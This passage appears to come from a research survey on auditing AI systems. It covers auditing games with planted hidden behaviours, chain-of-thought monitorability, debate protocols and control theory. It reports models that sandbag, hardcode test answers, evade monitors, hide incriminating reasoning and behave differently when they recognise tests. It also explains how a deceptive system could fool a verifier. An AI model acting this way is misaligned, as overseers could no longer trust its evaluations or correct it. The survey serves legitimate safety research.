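Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a model that secretly tried to get high scores from the reward models that grade AI answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. The techniques included sparse autoencoders and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

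Four teams and one model are too few for comparing tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
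2. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model with ordinary chat and one extra tool.
3. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if a separate model judged any of them to be right.
4. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
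| Many generated conversations in which it writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or alter its internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by more than three percentage points.

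The investigator agent was partly at fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Uplift measures the explanation and its user together, so a better investigator might get more from the same tool.

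The way the researchers planted a behaviour also mattered. Averaged over the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Planting can leave traces that have little to do with how a model behaves in use. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

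Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals were still much more successful with some training methods than with others. A habit was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data than when they had added it afterwards. It was generally much harder to find in a further set of models that had learned it from another model's answers.

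Habits that nobody plants arise during ordinary training, so the harder cases are probably more realistic. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor searched for biases planted in clinical models and did best with race, then gender, then age. When it had no access to the models' internals, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias. A bias that a model never states would therefore be harder to find, and probably more worrying.

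All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behavior, so the agent never has to decide whether a model has one. Investigators did have to decide this in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

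Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it an unreliable way to identify the sandbaggers. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify them, so the technique can still be useful for that task. This supports the pragmatists' advice to name the task first. However, two sandbagging models are too few to show how often the technique would work, and models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore than models that underperform without such training.

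### Simulation tests

An explanation of a decision should help someone predict what the system would do if the input were slightly different. A simulation test measures whether it does. Researchers usually plant a cue in the input, such as a note beside an exam question saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model's answer changes when they remove the note, the note helped cause the original answer, and a good explanation should have mentioned it.

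Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a test without planted causes. An AI investigator read a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and picked out unexpected behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that picks a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names of the two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. Gemma made a mistake about the range in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

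Thousands of such experiments gave Karvonen and colleagues a set of questions with known answers:

1. A predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour.
2. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved it by 15 or less.
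3. A second predictor does the same, but can also consult a tool that reads the model's internal activity up to five times.
4. The difference between their scores is the tool's uplift.

Karvonen and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and two newer tools that describe internal activity in ordinary language, choosing all three because they had worked in auditing games. None helped with either of the two main models they studied, and replacing Claude with predictors from OpenAI and Google made no difference.

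They also have a plausible explanation. A planted secret shows up as something out of place, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, which the predictor is given. The predictor needs the link between that cause and the behaviour, and one of the language-based tools stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

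This is the clearest evidence so far that success on planted problems may not carry over. It doesn't apply to every pragmatic method, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter a model's activity, like the one used on Sonnet 4.5. They did so because altering the activity comes close to running the experiment itself. Anyone with access to the model can also answer their questions without an explanation, by making the edit and observing the result. They chose such questions because they can check the answers, and they regard failure as a bad sign for questions they can't check, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so.

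Testing with planted hints can make a method look better than it is in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts on a training method meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. The method produced a gain of 35 percentage points with planted hints and 2 points on more general questions.

Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour worked better. Two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on naturally occurring behaviour also got better at predicting the effects of planted hints, which they had not seen in training. But in another test, a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so there is no sign that the models used private knowledge of themselves. When the researchers trained models to explain themselves in their own words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong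 ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Whether an explanation has positive or negative uplift can therefore depend on the reader.

### Monitorability tests

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to obtain, and developers already use it to catch misbehaviour. But it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used a planted hint without mentioning it. Those models are now old. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations, without planted hints.

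OpenAI's researchers think the right standard is monitorability, not faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning or other signals. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it, so the text only has to contain what the monitor needs for its task.

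OpenAI introduced its tests in December 2025. Suppose testers add a note to a maths problem suggesting that the answer is 42, then run the model 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. If the model answers 42 in 24 runs with the note and 3 without, the note's effect is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It accounts for about 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, of the 42s in the first group, so a monitor should not have to attribute all of them to the note. The monitor then reads the reasoning and judges which answers the note affected.

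The score, g-mean², is in its basic form the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves alone 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Chance can distort this score. Even if a note has no effect, the answer it suggests will be slightly more common with the note about half the time, and the monitor will then lose points for missing an influence that didn't exist. In one training run, a model's score on a sandbagging test appeared to fall, as if the model were learning to hide its reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that it had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. They now use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether a note had an effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. If the same runs were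 used for both, the problems selected would tend to be those where chance had exaggerated the effect.

Some of OpenAI's tests look for behaviour that arises without a planted note, for instance in impossible coding tasks, where a model can admit failure or fake a solution. These tests are closer to natural problems, but OpenAI only reports a score when there are at least three cases of the behaviour, so they can't measure how well a monitor would catch something that models have hardly ever done.

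*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model rates whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The method does not require the model being tested to misbehave. Several leading models did well on difficult problems in October 2025. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, say the method measures only how a model normally reasons, and that developers still have to test models that try to evade a monitor.

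Such tests looked reassuring until recently. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as a safety advantage. That advantage is weaker in GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

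OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. But its standard tests also showed a decrease in monitorability, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Another passage, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, states that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors even better.

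The decline makes one of OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, Astra may have received fewer partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

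Design changes could make models even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

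OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the models' reasoning. Tools that read internal activity are the obvious candidates, but Karvonen and colleagues' results give developers little reason to rely on current tools for behaviour that nobody put there on purpose.

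## Whether weaker guarantees survive a system that misleads its examiners

Most of the weaker guarantees rest on a sample of a system's decisions or explanations. Sampling works only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A system that chooses its behaviour or explanations to pass the check can do well on the sample and badly everywhere else. Anyone who relies on an average-case guarantee has to show that the system doesn't do this, or that the check works even if it does.

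### The unfairness of explainability

Brcic and Yampolskiy have a theorem about such systems. They take their three roles (decision maker, explainer and verifier) and suppose that the decision maker is dishonest. It earns a reward, which they call malignant gain, when its decision is harmful and the verifier accepts it anyway. The theorem has two parts:

- Unless the verifier has the full record of the computation or something equivalent, she can't tell which of the explanations consistent with the decision is the true one.
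- The malignant gain increases as the decision maker gets better models of the reward, the explainer and the verifier.

A decision maker that explains itself can choose the decision and the explanation together, so to mislead the verifier it only has to predict the verifier. If somebody else's program writes the explanation, the decision maker has to predict that program too. This makes misleading the verifier harder, but a decision maker with perfect models of both would still succeed.

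The survey offers only a proof sketch, labeled as such. The first part is close to a tautology, since observations can't separate two explanations that fit them equally well, though more observations might. The second part is plausible if the explainer and the verifier never change, because a decision maker can ignore any information that doesn't help it. But a verifier who knows that a system has studied her can start choosing her checks at random, and the sketch doesn't cover this. It also doesn't give the size of the gain, which is why the worst-case gap matters.

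### A lender with eight types of applicant

The worst-case gap depends on how complex an explanation is allowed to be and how closely it must match the decisions the verifier has seen. The gap can be measured by the number of harmful rules that still fit a harmless explanation, or by the harm the worst of them does.

A small example shows how the two measures differ. A lender approves or refuses each of eight types of applicant, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The verifier has seen decisions on five types, and the lender's explanation is "approve all". Any rule that refuses any type of applicant counts as harmful.

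If the explanation has to match all five decisions, the rule must approve those five types but can approve or refuse each of the three unseen types. Eight rules fit, and seven of them are harmful. If the verifier tolerates one mismatch, the rule can approve all five types or refuse any one of them. That makes six possibilities, each with eight ways to treat the unseen types, so 48 rules fit and 47 of them are harmful.

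| Types audited | Harmful rules that fit exactly | Harmful rules with one mismatch allowed | Most types refused, exact fit | Most types refused, one mismatch allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

This answers, for a small case, the survey's question about what happens when an explanation has to match only most of the observed decisions. Tolerating one mismatch lets through nearly seven times as many harmful rules, but the worst of them refuses only one more type of applicant. Auditing a sixth type shrinks the gap on either measure, but auditing can never close it while one mismatch is tolerated. Even after checking all eight types, a verifier who forgives one mismatch will accept a lender that refuses everyone of one type.

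A longer explanation wouldn't help here, because "approve all" already covers every applicant. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conjecture that simpler explanations widen the gap applies to explanations that leave some cases undecided, such as "income too low".

The table counts what is possible, but a verifier can do better than it implies by choosing her audits at random. If the lender has to fix its rule before she draws five types, a rule that refuses three types goes undetected only if she misses all three, which has a probability of 1 in 56. A rule that refuses one type goes undetected with a probability of 3 in 8. The lender regains its advantage if it knows which types she will draw or can tell an audit from ordinary business, because it could then approve everyone during the audit and refuse whomever it liked afterwards.

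### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Random audits also assume that the verifier can judge each decision when she sees it. If she can't, she needs help from a system that can. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), that help comes from a second explainer that tries to deceive. The design has three programs:

- Merlin looks at the whole input and selects a small part of it that should lead to the right answer.
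- Morgana also selects a small part, but tries to bring about the wrong answer.
- Arthur sees one selected part, without knowing who chose it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. If every photograph contains sea and sky and either a boat or an island, Merlin could show Arthur the sea for a boat and the sky for an island. Arthur would always be right, but the "explanations" would be worthless. Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which leads him to answer "island". Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when shown only sea or sky, so Merlin has to show him the boat or island itself.

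The scheme has its own versions of completeness and soundness, and testers can measure both. Completeness means that in each class Arthur answers correctly from Merlin's selections with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that Morgana gets him to name the wrong class with probability at most ε_s. Wäldchen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the chance that another input containing the same part belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

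precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s).

The guarantee depends heavily on k, which equals κ/α. If both errors are 5%, the precision is at least 90% when k is 1. The bound falls to 71% when k is 6, and to 44%, worse than a coin toss, when k is 20.

The quantity α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where she could use one of his selections. If she searches much less well than he does, α is small and the bound is poor. The other quantity, κ, measures a peculiarity of the data, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with a set of fruit and fish pictures for which κ is 6. One class has six pictures, each showing a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other class has six pictures, each showing a single fish, and one picture of all six fruits. If Merlin shows fruit for the first class and fish for the second, Arthur is right about 12 of the 14 pictures, and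 Morgana can fool him only on the other two. Yet each fruit appears once in each class, so an apple is no evidence of either.

Nobody knows how to confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find misleading features of this kind even if a dataset contained them. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, measured precision always exceeded the bound they calculated by assuming a modest k. The bound was tight when Merlin could show a large part of the image and loose when he could show very little. These results are encouraging, but the tests used only small images.

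Their other experiment is closer to the lender example. Using census data, they trained a system to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for giving a person's sex as the reason. Without a soundness requirement, the system discriminated and gave harmless-looking reasons. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin gave the person's sex anyway. A much larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about what guessing would achieve, so the system could no longer discriminate reliably.

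They had first removed marital status and relationship from the data, because both are strongly correlated with sex and Merlin could have used them as stand-ins for it. An auditor would then at least have seen "marital status" given as the reason, but she would have had to recognise that it stood for sex.

Within these limits, the method narrows the worst-case gap because it makes harmless explanations hard to find for harmful rules. It applies only to systems designed so that Arthur decides from the selected part alone, so a bank can't add it to a network it already uses. Arthur can be simple, but an auditor needs her own Morgana, roughly as capable as the lender's Merlin. If a form has 14 facts and Merlin may show seven, she can try all 3,432 possible selections. She can't do this with long texts or large images, so a lender with much more computing power would keep the advantage that Brcic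 and Yampolskiy describe. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method from pixels to higher-level concepts, but still assumes that κ is bounded.

### Debate and arguments nobody can check

Debate also sets one capable system against another, and it can handle questions whose answers can't be shown to be right with a short piece of evidence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements before a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one system writes a large program and the other claims that one function is wrong, they can narrow their disagreement to, say, which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

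In theory, debate makes a weak judge very powerful, but the original result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false.

Factoring gives an example of these obfuscated arguments. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims separately for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to factor the number, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. The judge sees only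 a long argument and an opponent who insists that it contains an error, and a dishonest opponent could say the same of a correct argument.

Making the debaters write out every step would help, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a full argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error:

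1. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It gains points if it has the direction of the error right and loses points if it has it wrong.
4. The chosen subclaim becomes the next question, and they continue until a person can judge the claim directly.

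If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. A prover that picks one and claims 90% is too low gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time. This averages to zero, so the prover can't expect to gain from an error it can't locate.

The drawback is that correct arguments have to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of studies support a drug, and ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time. A prover that knows only fragile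 arguments for a true answer loses. The protocol is therefore sound but not complete, which Agarwal's trilemma allows. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least a certain amount on average, and that a good estimator can make a frequently dishonest prover earn less. With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and a ρ of 4, a useful training signal should appear after roughly 1,000 debates. An opponent who challenged subclaims at random would need about 100,000.

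However, the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Since ρ can't exceed q, stability helps least in the debates that need the least computation. The proof builds its estimator with a procedure that needs to know the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to others. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

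The judge in this protocol can be much weaker than the debaters, but the theorem assumes that he is right about every small claim he has to decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include systematic human mistakes and information that debaters might hide in their subclaims among the unsolved problems. The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. In one version of the theorem, even if the assumptions fail extremely rarely, the answers to a small share of questions can still be wrong, and those may be the questions where errors do the most harm.

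### Models that recognise tests

Merlin-Arthur classifiers and debate both limit how much a system can mislead its examiners during a check. Neither constrains a system that behaves differently once the check is over. Such a system has to recognise when it is being checked, and language models have become fairly good at this.

Deception can greatly weaken a statistical guarantee. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The 3/n limit on its failure rate in that situation then rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the tests place no limit on that rate.

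Early evidence that models recognise tests came from what they wrote in their reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These remarks give only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

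Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it looked like a real task. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the lab Neo Research also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that it had risen from almost nothing in a few months.

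These figures show what models can do when someone asks them. A model might never consider the question unprompted, or might lie when asked. Li and colleagues also had to use public conversations, which may not resemble a company's real traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a method that doesn't depend on asking. In all six models examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But a model may carry this information without using it.

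Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour matters more, and the evidence on this is mixed. It evidently did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the recognition. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. However, several of these models were small or old, and being told about monitoring is different from detecting it.

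*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In another study it cites, recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling that reaction varied independently. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

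Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seem to have depended heavily on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

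Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. The Sonnet result shows that developers can't count on tests to make models look worse, so they can't treat the results as a safe overestimate of the danger. A gap of ten points or more in an unknown direction is also far too big for anyone who wants to certify a failure rate below 1%.

Anthropic's latest figures don't settle whether awareness of being tested makes a model look better or worse either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and in 43% of them a judge concluded that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card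 barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on how the model looked. The objection is fair, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway would not weaken the guarantee.

### Measuring the gap with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure the gap if they already know what a model does when nobody is checking. Auditing games supply such models, but they mostly measure whether an investigator finds the secret. To measure the worst-case gap, researchers would also have to vary the explanation and what the model knows about the verifier:

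1. One team trains many models to make lending decisions. Some treat everyone fairly, and others refuse certain applicants according to a rule that the team has recorded.
2. Each model's decisions come with an explanation of at most 10, 100 or 1,000 words. In half of the runs the model writes it, and in the other half a separate program does.
3. A verifier who doesn't know the rules audits a fixed number of decisions and accepts or rejects each model. She repeats this with different numbers of audits and different tolerances for mismatches.
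4. The first team then runs the accepted models on all types of applicant and counts the wrongful refusals.

The highest rate of wrongful refusal among the accepted models estimates the gap. Brcic and Yampolskiy's conjecture predicts that this rate will fall as the explanations get longer. Their theorem predicts that it will rise if the models could learn how the verifier decides, and that a separate explainer will make this harder. The fair models are needed because a verifier who rejects every model would otherwise get a perfect score.

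Researchers could also isolate the effect of test recognition by running the same cases once as an obvious audit and once inside what looks like ordinary work, and recording how much each model's decisions change. They could check methods for correcting the difference too. In one study cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could see that the correction worked because they had planted the difference.

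The number of models limits what such an experiment can establish. AuditBench has 56 harmful models. Even if the verifier rejected all of them, up to about 5% of similar models could still get past her, and the true limit would be higher because the 56 share only 14 behaviours. The worst model in any collection is also unlikely to be the worst possible. Planted habits are often easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the gap for a commercial model is probably wider than the one researchers would measure.

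## Whether explaining a system helps to control it

If a system can mislead its examiners, they don't have a good explanation of what it does. They may still be able to control it, just as people rode horses long before anybody understood a horse's brain. Some researchers think that control requires understanding. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that "state controllability is impossible without observability", meaning that nobody can control a system's internal state without being able to infer it from outside. Others think that each can advance without the other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a better understanding of how a language model works may not reveal how best to change its behaviour.

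If controlling a system requires understanding it, every limit on explanation also limits control. If it doesn't, developers could control systems that nobody can explain, and a good explanation might not help them change anything.

### Controllability and observability

Control theory gives both words exact meanings. A linear system has an internal state x, which is a list of numbers. An operator chooses an input u at each step and sees an output y:

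x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the input affects it, and C which part of the state the operator sees. The system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is observable if the operator can always work out the starting state from the inputs and outputs over several steps.

The survey's claim fails for a system with only two numbers in its state. Let A be diag(1, 2), B be (1, 1) and C be (1, 0). Written out, this is

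x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

A system whose state is two numbers is controllable if B and AB point in different directions. Here B is (1, 1) and AB is (1, 2), so the system is controllable. For example, the operator can move the state from (0, 0) to (3, 5) by entering 2, which takes it to (2, 2), and then 1. The system would be observable if C and CA pointed in different directions, but both are (1, 0). The second number in the state never affects the output, so the operator can't infer it.

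Brcic and Yampolskiy derive their claim from duality, which relates a system to its transpose. In the transpose, A is flipped along its diagonal, and the input and output vectors swap places. A system is observable exactly when its transpose is controllable. The transpose of this example has input vector (1, 0), so its input never reaches the second number. The transpose is therefore uncontrollable, as duality implies, but this result applies to the transpose and not to the original system.

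The claim is closer to the truth for feedback, in which a controller keeps correcting its inputs in response to the outputs. The operator reached (3, 5) only because she knew exactly where the system started. If x₂ had started at 0.01, it would have ended at 5.04, and the error would have kept doubling. Feedback can't correct this error, because two copies of the system that differ only in whether x₂ starts at 0 or 0.01 produce the same outputs. A controller that works from outputs gives both copies the same inputs, so the gap between their x₂ values doubles at every step, and the controller can keep at most one copy within bounds. The output may look perfect even as x₂ grows. If x₁ starts at 0 and the operator does nothing, y stays at 0 while x₂ grows from 0.01 to over ten million in 30 steps.

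If x₂ halved at each step instead of doubling, a wrong guess about it would soon stop mattering. Feedback from outputs therefore requires less than full observability. Any part of the state that doesn't decay on its own must affect the output and respond to the input.

Language models aren't linear, so these tests don't apply to them directly. But an agent that collects passwords while filing normal-looking reports has the same structure as the example. An overseer needs to see only the parts of such an agent's internal state that could grow into serious harm without showing in its reports.

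### What a weaker overseer needs

Older results about regulators, such as Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, seem to require more. Yampolskiy uses this theorem to argue that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

In the theorem, a regulator sees a system's state and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If two responses to one state led to different outcomes, the regulator could reduce the variation by sticking to one of them. If they led to the same outcome, the second response would add needless complexity.

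The "model" in the theorem is this rule from states to responses, and it can be very crude. If one response is best in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response, and its model contains no information about the system. The theorem also judges regulation by how predictable the outcome is, regardless of whether it is good, so a car that always ends up in the same ditch counts as perfectly regulated. The theorem covers only optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who needs only adequate control, though Brcic and Yampolskiy would like to see a version that does.

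Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to adequate control. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any given response, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances can't keep the system to fewer than D/R possible outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes remain. An overseer who faces 1,000 disturbances and insists on a single outcome needs 1,000 responses, but if she accepts any of 100 outcomes, ten may be enough. She may need more in practice because the law, as the survey notes, assumes perfect information and unlimited speed.

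An off switch avoids the law's limit because the assumption doesn't hold for it. If "off" is the same harmless state whatever the system was doing, one response deals with all 1,000 disturbances, which is why corrigibility requires so little understanding from the overseer. This advantage disappears if the consequences of switching off depend on the situation, as they do for a car, which may be in a garage or on a motorway.

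Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in 2000. They measured uncertainty about a system's state in bits and showed that each bit a controller observes lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best controller that observes nothing. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of eight states, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the controller can only shift it around the cycle of eight by a chosen number of places. Shifting the machine without observing it leaves all eight states equally likely. If the controller first learns whether the machine is in the upper or lower half, it can move the machine to the lower half when necessary, which leaves four possible states, or two bits of uncertainty.

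A controller can reduce uncertainty without observing the system, although the survey describes this limit as if observed information were the only way to do so. For example, a reset button that sends all eight states to the same one removes three bits without any observation.

Adequate control again requires less information. If a machine has 1,024 equally likely states and the overseer is content with any of 256, she has to remove two bits of uncertainty instead of ten. An explanation has to supply the right two bits, and thousands of irrelevant facts wouldn't help her. If the system falsifies what she sees, she receives less information. She doesn't have to be as capable as the system, but she must be able to distinguish the situations that call for different responses.

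### Which outputs a prompt can reach

People usually control language models with prompts, which they can write without knowing anything about the model's internals. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied how far this control extends. They fixed a short piece of text, put different prompts in front of it, and called a token reachable if some prompt made it the model's most likely next token.

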